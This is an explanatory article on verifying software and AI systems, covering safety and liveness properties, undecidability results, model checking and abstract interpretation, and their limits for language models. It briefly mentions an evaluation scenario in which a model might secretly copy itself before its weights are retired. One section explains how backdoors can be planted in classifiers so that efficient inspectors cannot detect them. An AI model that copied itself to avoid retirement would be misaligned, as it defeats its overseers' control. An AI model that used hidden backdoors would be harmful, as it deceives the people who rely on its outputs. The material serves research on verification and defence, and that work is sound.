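# Verifying What Complex Software and AI Systems Can Do

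## What does it mean to know everything a system can do?

In computing, verification means showing that a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Engineers verify the software in lifts, aircraft and banks before anyone relies on it, so that they can find faults before those faults cause accidents. They can test the system, which means running it and watching what happens. They can also use formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, or an algorithm that works through every case, to cover everything that can happen in a stated model of the system. Engineers and researchers developed both methods for programs that people wrote line by line, and now also have to apply them to language models, which are neural networks that generate responses by calculating probabilities for the next piece of text.

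### A lift with 144 states

The controller of a lift that serves three floors might keep track of which floor the car is at (three possibilities), whether the doors are open or shut (two), whether the motor is stopped, going up or going down (three), and which of the three call buttons are lit (eight combinations). The values of all these at one moment make up a state, which is everything the system stores that can affect what it does next. This controller has 3 × 2 × 3 × 8 = 144 states.

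A trace is one run of the system, written as a sequence of states. In the trace below, someone on floor 2 calls a car standing at floor 0.

| Step | Floor | Doors | Motor | Lit buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | shut | stopped | none |
| 2 | 0 | shut | stopped | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | shut | up | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | shut | up | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | shut | stopped | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | open | stopped | none |

The behaviour space is the set of all traces the controller can produce, over every pattern of button presses, every starting state and every environment under consideration. It is much bigger than the set of states. If passengers may press any combination of the three buttons at each step, there are 8^20 (about 10^18) input histories of twenty steps, and the lift can run for longer than that.

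*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program halts. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. Knowing everything a system can do therefore requires being able to tell, for any property that matters, whether the system can produce a sequence outside it. It does not require a list of every sequence, which would be too long for anyone to read.

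### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties worth proving into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program finishes and that, if it finishes, its answer is right. Lamport later explained that he needed broader notions than these because few programs made of several simultaneous processes are designed to finish.

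For the lift, "the motor never runs while the doors are open" is a safety property. It rules out 48 of the 144 states, one for each combination of three floors, two directions and eight button patterns. The lift has the property if no trace enters any of these states. "The car eventually reaches every floor that calls it" is a liveness property.

The two differ in what it takes to refute them, and Alpern and Schneider made the difference exact:

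- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite opening part that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P.

Once the car has moved with its doors open, nothing it does later can undo the violation. But a ten-minute wait on floor 2 doesn't refute the claim that the car will eventually arrive, since it may still come. A counterexample, meaning a concrete input or trace that breaks the specification, has to be endless here, such as a loop in which the car shuttles forever between floors 0 and 1 because people there keep pressing the buttons. Engineers can avoid this by setting a deadline. "The car arrives within two minutes" is a safety property, because a recording slightly longer than two minutes can refute it. Wayne, in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, classes a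 server's maximum response time as a safety property for the same reason.

A specification usually needs both safety and liveness properties. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system which does nothing satisfies every safety property. A lift bolted to the ground floor, for instance, would never move with its doors open. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "the doors stay shut until the car reaches the calling floor, and it does reach it", the first clause is the safety property and the second is the liveness property.

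### Checking the system and checking the specification

The safety property above is also wrong, at least for real lifts. The European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014) requires an interlocking device that stops the car from starting to move unless all the landing doors are shut and locked. But it allows landing movements with the doors open in specified zones, provided the levelling speed is controlled. Levelling lines the car up with the floor. A good lift that does this with open doors would violate the safety property, and preventing it from doing so might leave a step for passengers to trip over.

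Checking the controller against the simple rule would never reveal this. Engineers therefore separate verification from validation, which means showing that the specification is what people need. NASA's systems engineering guidance, *Product Validation*, describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done". It warns that some systems pass verification but fail validation and then need extensive rework. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, explain that validation is hard to automate because it takes human judgement to compare a description with actual needs, whereas verification compares two descriptions, such as a design and a program.

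A checker is sound if it never reports a false property as true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case it accepts. A program that visits every reachable state of the three-floor lift and looks for the 48 forbidden ones is both. No checker can be both for all programs and all interesting properties, a limit that goes back to Alan Turing, so designers have to choose whether to give up soundness or completeness.

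Testing can make a program look correct when it isn't, because a thousand clean runs don't rule out a fault in the next one. Java compilers err in the other direction. The language requires a program to give each variable a value before using it, and the compiler rejects a program if any path through its text skips that step, even when a human reader can see that the path never runs. This caution causes little trouble here, but elsewhere it can produce many false alarms, and Pezzè and Young doubt that people can cope with a long list of reported faults when most of them are spurious.

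### How many cases there are

Pezzè and Young illustrate the scale with a Java method that only adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. (Their text says 30,000 years, which is an arithmetic slip.) A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying them all at the same rate would take about 10^22 years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

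Memory has a similar effect. The lift controller has 144 states with three floors, 61,440 with ten and about 126 million with twenty, because each new call button doubles the number of button patterns.

Timing can multiply the cases even when the input is fixed. Two processes of fifty steps each can interleave in about 10^29 orders, and a fault may show up in only a few of them. Lamport concluded that exhaustive testing of concurrent programs was impossible, and that a program without a proof would probably contain subtle errors that cause occasional mysterious failures.

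A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10^80. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is still a modest length, the count is 10^5000.

There are too many cases to check one by one, but that does not rule out knowing what a system does in all of them. A short argument about how binary addition carries digits covers all 2^128 inputs at once, because the inputs share a structure that we can describe. It is much harder to describe what the 10^100 prompts to a language model have in common.

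### What is different about a language model

A reviewer can find the line in the lift controller's code that checks the doors before starting the motor, but a language model has no such line. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how these models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its units. Anyone who has the weights can inspect every multiplication the model performs, but nobody chose each weight individually, and there are no comments explaining which ones matter for medical advice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, judge that researchers do not yet understand model internals well enough to evaluate safety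 from them rigorously, so practically all useful assessments are based on behaviour.

The output is different too. Given a prompt x, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token accordingly, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

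The same prompt can therefore lead to many responses, and what one would like to know is the whole distribution over them. This has an awkward consequence for safety properties. The standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities makes every probability greater than zero, so under plain sampling almost any text has some chance of following almost any prompt. Read strictly, "the model never produces this sentence" is then false for nearly every sentence. Yet if each of a sentence's 20 tokens has a probability of one in a million, the sentence has a probability of 10^-120, and nobody will ever see it. A usable requirement for a language model generally needs a threshold in it. (Operators can also discard unlikely tokens, or always take the likeliest one. That does make some responses impossible, but it leaves open which ones, across all those prompts.)

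Verification also requires a specification of what to check. Checking whether the motor is running with the doors open means testing two stored values, but "harmful" and "honest" have no complete formal definition. Some examples from Bengio and colleagues suggest why. One user asks about key weaknesses in national strategies against biological threats. The same answer could serve a student or an attacker, so no rule about the text alone can separate the two cases. Another user asks whether the blood thinner warfarin suits a 75-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls, and judging the reply takes medical expertise and time. A third asks what to say to relatives who disagree about euthanasia for a comatose uncle, and people disagree about what a correct reply would be.

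Some narrower requirements can be exact. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a policy that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. This is a safety property in the technical sense, and engineers could enforce it on the software through which a language model acts, whatever text the model produces. The policy would block one way for secrets to leak, but it would not stop the model from giving bad advice.

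### Can it ever, how often, and what in actual use?

Someone who asks what a system can do may want to know whether it can ever do a certain thing, how often it will, or what it will do in actual use. Good evidence on one of these questions may be nearly useless for answering another.

A single example is enough to show that a system can do something, and testing is a good way to find one. Showing that it can never do something requires covering every possible behaviour, by proof or by exhaustive search. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that such proofs could not yet be scaled to large models.

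The word "can" has a second meaning in AI research. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behaviour. A capability is more than a possibility. A program that types random characters could in principle type any mathematical proof, but it has no ability to prove anything. A model can also have a capability without a propensity to use it. For example, it may be able to explain how to make a bioweapon without tending to do so.

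Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, argue that capabilities are not enough to predict behaviour. They describe an earlier experiment that compared two predictors of performance. One used only the demands that questions place on capabilities, and the other also used estimated propensities. Adding propensities made a difference for one trait, the tendency to answer without the necessary information, on tests where half the questions could not be answered from the text supplied. The result is narrow, and Romero and colleagues expect many propensities to be irrelevant to any given task.

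How often a system does something is a property of all its runs together. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a requirement that a service's mean response time, over all executions, be under one second. A slow run doesn't necessarily violate this requirement if slow runs are rare, and a fast run can't confirm that the service meets it. Wayne notes that such an average is neither a safety nor a liveness property. Evidence for it has to come from a sample of many runs, drawn from a stated mix of inputs and reported with a statistical margin of error.

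The mix of inputs matters. Suppose the lift jams only when people on all three floors press their buttons within the same second. If a tester presses each button at random, on average once every thousand seconds, the three presses will coincide about once in 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. In a building where everyone leaves for lunch at noon, the lift might jam every day.

Predicting what a system will do in actual use requires knowing its operating distribution, the mix of inputs and situations it encounters. Records of use are the most direct evidence of this mix, but a new system has none. Its developers have to rely on tests, and they need some reason to think the tests resemble actual use.

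Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that resemblance for one popular kind of test, which involves describing a situation to a language model and asking what it would do. In their example, the prompt states that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and the model must say whether it would. An agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as email and a file system, would instead get lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office chat and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. It would have to work out what the email implied, and it could respond with any command its tools accept. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that the model's answers are unlikely to be representative of the agent's behaviour, though they call their case preliminary and the question empirically open.

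## Can a program's behaviour be worked out in general?

No checker can be both sound and complete for every program because no general method can determine whether a program ever stops, a question that looks simpler than most safety requirements.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, D, existed. Given the text of a program and an input, D would always finish, and would output "halts" if the program stops on that input and "loops" if it runs forever. Someone could then write a program G that takes any program's text and runs D with that text as both the program and the input. G then enters an endless loop if D outputs "halts", and stops if D outputs "loops". When G is run on its own text, D's output is wrong in either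 case, so D cannot exist.

The halting problem carries over to safety. Suppose an engineer wants a perfect checker for one forbidden act, such as deleting a customer's files. Given any program P and input x, build a program Q that does the following:

1. Run P on x in a sealed simulation, so that nothing P does can touch the real files.
2. If the simulation finishes, delete the files.

Program Q deletes the files if program P halts on input x, and otherwise never deletes them. A checker that could always determine whether a program deletes the files could therefore also determine whether any program halts on a given input, which is impossible.

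Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, takes this construction from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues and adds a concrete case. A program checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if one is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true. Searches up to 4 × 10^18 have found no exception, but a larger number could be one. If a program is unsafe, running it for long enough will always reveal this, but no run without a violation, however long, can prove that a program is safe.

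Henry Rice published a more general result in 1953. It covers every property of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it produces for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the result doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. An algorithm can easily check whether a program's description has more than 100 states, for example, but safety depends on what the program does.

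### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems are about a single checker that has to handle every program, so they don't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, if a program's code only prints a greeting and stops, a reader can see that it deletes no files.

These results also do not apply to finite systems. Take a program with m bits of memory that uses no randomness and receives no new input. If it has not deleted the files after 2^m steps, it never will, because it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever. A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes outputting "don't know".

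Engineers therefore have three options. They can limit the system, as the Ethereum blockchain does by capping the computation each transaction may use. They can accept false alarms. The Linux operating system, for instance, accepts small extensions called eBPF programs into its core only if a checker can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Or they can require every program to come with a proof that it is safe, which a simple checker can verify even if the proof was hard to find. Safe programs without a known proof are then rejected.

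A safety check can raise false alarms on many safe models. Pérez-Acle tried a crude rule on every possible model with three, four or five states, passing a model only if the forbidden act appeared nowhere in it. The rule never passed an unsafe model, but it passed only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five, because it also rejected models that contained the forbidden act but had no trace that could reach it.

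### What checking costs on a finite machine

Real computers have finite memory, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but there are usually far too many states to visit one by one. Model checkers, which search a system's reachable states automatically, can often avoid visiting each state individually, but they still have bad worst cases. Deciding whether a system described by a short program can reach a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially (like n² or n³) with the size of the problem. This is because a short program can carry out any such computation and then enter the forbidden state if the answer is yes. A checker that was fast on all short programs would solve all of these problems quickly, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

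Neural networks have a related difficulty. In a ReLU network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range leads to an output in a given range. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. Here a proposed solution can be a list of which units output their sum and which output zero. Given that list, standard methods for linear inequalities can quickly check whether a matching input exists, but a network with n units has 2^n possible lists.

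The hardness proof builds networks that encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or c", holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. (For "not a", the network uses 1 − a.) The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses only if the puzzle is solved. Extra units stop the inputs from cheating with fractions, such as a third each. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the network's output can reach that total could therefore quickly solve the puzzle. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof in 2021, and showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer.

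These results concern the worst networks, and an ordinary one may be much easier to check. It is also less clear than it used to be how fast the worst-case running time must grow. Many researchers assumed that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). OpenAI has refuted this, according to a passing mention in IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, an article about a separate result on encryption. NP-completeness still rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP, but it does not imply that exponential time is needed.

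In the 1980s, Stephen Wolfram argued that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no way to find their state after t steps with much less work than running all t steps. This is hard to prove for a particular system, but Pérez-Acle proved a version of it for checkers, programs that decide whether another program performs the forbidden act within T steps. Someone can write a short program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes in much less than T steps, it is wrong about this program. A checker that is always right must therefore, in the worst case, take roughly as long as running the program in a sandbox and watching it.

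Ordinary programs are rarely so hard to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Real software is not random, so the rates would differ, but the experiment suggests the worst cases mostly come from deliberate design.

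Irreducibility doesn't make every property hard to establish. Rule 30, one of Wolfram's examples, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours'. The pattern that grows from one black cell looks random, but it can't spread more than one cell per step on either side, because at each step a cell can affect only itself and its neighbours.

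### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

When someone else supplies a system, they may have deliberately designed it to hide some of its behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the bank approves it. The researchers showed several ways to plant such a backdoor, which differ in what they hide and from which inspectors.

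| Where the attacker plants it | What the inspector has | What the inspector cannot find | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, through an added signature check | The ability to query the classifier | Any input on which it differs from the original | One-way functions exist |
| A cosine network with random features | All the weights and training data | Whether there is a backdoor | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
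| A ReLU network with random features | All the weights and training data | Whether there is a backdoor | Sparse PCA is hard |

In each case the guarantee is against inspectors whose computing time grows only polynomially. An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor.

The signature version uses digital signatures, like those on software updates, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and switches its decision if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the switch would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the signature check, so someone who reads the code may notice it, but they still can't find a triggering input. The construction needs only a one-way function, which is easy to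 compute and hard to reverse.

For the cosine network, normal training draws the first layer of weights at random and then fits only the output layer. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but has a regular pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the decision. The rest of the training follows the normal procedure, so a proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would not expose the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. But the backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

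This affects checkers for robustness, the property that small changes to an input don't change the decision. An attacker can make a network in which every input is vulnerable, but which no efficient algorithm can tell from a robust one. A sound, efficient checker almost never certifies the vulnerable network, so it almost never certifies the robust one either.

The cosine and ReLU constructions apply to networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, which are much simpler than modern language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept. The bank could also weaken a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the classifier's decisions over slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the alterations are larger than the attacker's change, and larger alterations make the classifier less accurate.

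An attacker who can only tamper with the labels of training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if training can install a trigger rule from labelled examples, it has learned the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance. The defender needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly.

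### Have the cryptographic assumptions survived 2026?

The hardness assumption for the cosine network concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time. A group of outside cryptographers assessed it. According to IT-Administrator, the attack works on certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity, and Anthropic found no new attack on unstructured ones. The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues survives this attack because it relies on arbitrary lattices, with no such structure. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said that three accompanying papers had raised its confidence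 in unstructured lattices. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers behind the backdoors, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

A draft from August would be more serious if correct. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) reports that in it, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem that earlier work connects to lattices in general. Several of the draft's main proofs were only sketches, and the draft does not establish a break of the lattice assumption.

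On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish the details, but said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. A signature backdoor built on a broken scheme would no longer be safe from discovery. But an attacker could use another scheme, and the general theorem fails only if one-way functions don't exist. The published lattice results don't address the sparse PCA problem of finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy measurements.

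### Impossibility theorems about AI safety

Several papers in 2026 used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can fully verify the safety of AI. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers a record x of one interaction, containing the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, but a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove, for any particular x, that x both complies with the policy and has complexity above n. If it could, a program could search through the proofs for such a statement and print x. That program would need to contain only the proof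 rules and the number n, so it would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts x having complexity above n.

Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all complex interactions that comply. This doesn't follow, because the obstacle is proving that an interaction is complex. If the policy is that a binary output must begin with 0, half of all possible outputs comply, including extremely complex ones, and a checker can certify each of them by reading one digit. The theorem therefore puts no limit on checking compliance alone. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but if the conclusion were right, some compliant outputs would have no proof that a verifier could accept.

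Pérez-Acle's theorem concerns compliance. It assumes that an AI agent submits programs in a language that can express any computation, with no time limit, and that a gatekeeper needs finite, checkable evidence for every verdict. For the rule "never perform the forbidden act", the gatekeeper can eventually confirm every violation but cannot confirm every safe program. For "eventually answer every request", it has no method that confirms every compliant program and none that confirms every violating one. Compliance cannot always be confirmed because, for any program P, the agent could submit a program that responds to request number n by simulating P for n steps, then loops forever if P has stopped and answers if it hasn't. The submitted program answers every request only if P never halts, and no method can confirm that for every P that never halts. A similar argument applies to the requirement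 that a program's published output must not depend on a secret.

Any sound set of rules also leaves out some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. But a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it has to allow and no forbidden ones, and eBPF's checker works this way. The theorem is also a reason to write some requirements so that a finite trace can confirm them, which is possible for "publish a signed record before acting" but not for "never leak". With a time limit, all of the requirements become decidable, though deciding them may mean running the program for the whole time allowed.

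Gumbau Mezquita treats an AI as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and applies Rice's theorem to a fixed system facing unlimited inputs. For finite hardware, the paper uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one finite system, though the worst case is PSPACE-hard. The obstacle to certifying one model on known hardware is therefore the amount of computation required.

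The paper also considers systems that rewrite themselves according to a rule. If the rule destroys a safety property for some programs, under certain technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the property is that a program answers every question. Each new version starts by running its predecessor on questions 0 and 1. If both answers are the same number a, the new version answers a + 1 to everything, and otherwise it never answers. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it turns many programs that answer every question into programs that never answer. But if the first version answers 0 to everything, the next answers 1, the one after that answers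 2, and so on without end. A short induction proves that every version in this sequence answers every question. Developers can likewise try to prove that a restricted family of changes is safe, even though no method works for all changes.

As *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. It would have to forgo any good change whose benefit it couldn't prove.

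Another approach is to tolerate a small chance of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Over an unlimited series of proposals, the gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite number, while its chances of accepting a good one must add up to infinity so that improvement continues. The paper proves that a gate can meet both conditions in some settings but not in others. A gate that lets through one unsafe change in a million fails the first condition because its total grows without limit, but over a thousand proposals its chance of accepting any unsafe change is at most one in a thousand.

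## How can every reachable state be checked?

Model checking automatically searches every state that a finite system can reach. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France introduced the method in the early 1980s and shared the 2007 Turing Award for it. In *Turing Lecture* (2009), they recall that people had previously tried to prove programs correct by hand, which worked for small programs but was too hard for large ones.

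Model checking has four steps:

1. Describe the system as a set of states, with a starting state and the transitions that lead from each state to the next.
2. Write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time.
3. Run a program that explores every state the system can reach from the start.
4. Read the result, which is either a pass or a counterexample trace.

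### Two processes and two flags

Suppose that two processes, A and B, write to the same file. The code that does the writing is the critical section, and the file may become corrupted if both processes are in it at once. To prevent this, a programmer gives each process a flag that the other can read, and makes it repeat these steps:

1. Wait until the other process's flag is down.
2. Raise its own flag and enter the critical section.
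3. Leave the critical section and lower the flag.

Each process is either waiting (W), ready to raise its flag after seeing the other's flag down (R), or in the critical section with its flag up (C). Two letters therefore describe the whole system. In state RW, for instance, A is ready and B is waiting.

| Steps from start | State | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | WW | RW, WR |
| 1 | RW | CW, RR |
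| 1 | WR | RR, WC |
| 2 | CW | WW |
| 2 | RR | CR, RC |
| 2 | WC | WW |
| 3 | CR | WR, CC |
| 3 | RC | RW, CC |
| 4 | CC | WC, CW |

In temporal logic, G means "always" and F means "eventually". The requirement that the processes never write at the same time is

G ¬(A is in C ∧ B is in C),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The model checker starts at WW and follows every transition, keeping a record of the states it has visited so that it doesn't go round in circles. After four steps it reaches CC, which breaks the requirement, and it returns the trace:

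WW → RW → RR → CR → CC

A finds that B's flag is down. Before A raises its own flag, B finds that A's flag is down too. Both then raise their flags and enter. On a real computer the gap between checking and raising may last a few billionths of a second, so testers could run the program for months without seeing the fault.

One repair is for each process to raise its flag first and then wait until the other's flag is down. Each process is now outside with its flag down (O), waiting with its flag up (U) or in the critical section (C). The system has eight reachable states and CC isn't one of them, so the requirement holds. But if both processes raise their flags before either enters, the system reaches UU, where each waits for the other forever. This violates the liveness property that whenever A raises its flag, it eventually gets in, written G (A is in U → F (A is in C)).

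A checker can find this fault by working backwards. It starts with the set of states in which A is in the critical section, CO and CU. It then adds any state whose next states are all in the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The final set contains every state from which A is certain to enter. Here the set never grows. UO, for example, is not added because B might raise its flag before A enters, even though A could enter at once.

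Working backwards suits a temporal logic called CTL, which can distinguish what must happen from what may happen. AF p means that p happens in every possible future, and EF p means that it happens in at least one. AG EF start means that the system can get back to its starting state, whatever it has done so far. Emerson and colleagues note that the time needed to check a CTL formula grows only in proportion to the size of the state graph and the length of the formula, but the size of the graph is still a problem.

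### State explosion

Two processes with three positions each have 9 combined states, ten have 59,049 and twenty have about 3.5 billion. In general, n components with k states each can have up to k^n combined states, so twenty components with ten states each can have up to 10^20. Emerson and colleagues suggested in 2009 that visiting each state individually might be adequate for systems with about a million states. Researchers have found several ways to check larger systems.

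In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that a checker could work with whole sets of states at once by storing them as binary decision diagrams. Each node in such a diagram tests one bit of the state. The bits are always tested in the same order, and branches that continue identically are merged. For example, 2^63 of the possible 64-bit states, about 9 × 10^18, contain an even number of ones, but the diagram for this set needs only 127 of these nodes, because all that matters after each bit is whether the count so far is even or odd. The checker starts with a diagram of the initial states and repeatedly adds the states reachable in one more step until the diagram stops changing.

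*Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) presented the general method, which handled some systems with more than 10^20 states. Later refinements raised the figure to more than 10^120. The method can handle systems this large only if they are regular. For a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, the diagram for the middle digit of the result grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the questions.

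Partial-order reduction lets a checker visit fewer states when the order of two steps makes no difference. Two processes of fifty steps each have 51 × 51 = 2,601 combined states. If no step of one affects the other, and the property doesn't depend on their order, the checker can follow a single order and visit only 101 states. With ten such processes, it would visit 501 states instead of about 10^17. In the flag example, though, it matters whether A raises its flag before or after B reads it, so the checker has to try both orders, and one of them leads to the fault.

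Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples of a chosen length, k. It writes the question as one large logical formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a sequence of states that fits. For the first flag design, the formula has no solution when k is 1, 2 or 3, and when k is 4 the solution is a trace to CC. The general problem is NP-complete, like the 3-SAT puzzles in the previous section, but modern solvers are often fast on the formulas engineers produce. Emerson and colleagues cite a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells and 9,499 inputs, whose formula had four million variables. The solver found the shortest counterexample, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

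Finding no counterexample rules out only those of the lengths tried. It proves that there are none of any length if k is at least the number of steps needed to reach the most distant reachable state, but that number is usually hard to compute.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts with an over-approximation, a simpler description that includes every real behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. Any safety property that holds for this description therefore holds for the real system. Suppose a program sets a 32-bit number x to 0, keeps adding 2 to it, and must never let it equal 7. The first description ignores x, so the checker can't rule out 7 and returns a counterexample. It replays this on the real program, where x is still 0, so the counterexample is spurious. The checker then refines the description by adding two abstract states, one for odd x and one for even x. Because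 x starts even and adding 2 keeps it even, the checker can rule out 7 without examining each of the roughly two billion values x can take.

Microsoft's SLAM, a checker for device drivers, works this way. The refinement may never finish for programs with infinitely many states, because each new description may produce another spurious counterexample.

### Abstract interpretation

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed a related theory, abstract interpretation, in the 1970s. An analyser based on it reads the program's code and builds the over-approximation automatically. A simple version calculates with intervals instead of individual numbers. If x is in [0, 10], then 2x is in [0, 20] and 2x + 1 is in [1, 21]. This calculation covers every value of x, and zero is outside the last interval, so the program can safely divide by 2x + 1.

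Interval analysis can raise false alarms. To subtract one interval from another, the analyser takes the smallest and largest differences that their endpoints allow. If x is between 0 and 10, it calculates x − x as [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10], although the answer is always 0. If the program then divides by x − x + 1, which is always 1, the analyser calculates the divisor as [−9, 11] and warns of a division by zero that can't happen. This happens because the intervals record the range of each value but not that both values are the same x.

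Loops need an additional technique called widening. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and the program adds 1 as long as the counter is below 1,000. Tracking the counter's range after each pass would give [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, which would never end for a loop with no limit. The analyser instead jumps to a wider interval, such as [0, 1000], and checks whether another pass can take the counter outside it. The loop adds 1 only to values up to 999, so the result is at most 1,000 and the interval is correct however many times the loop runs.

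### Astrée and Airbus flight-control software

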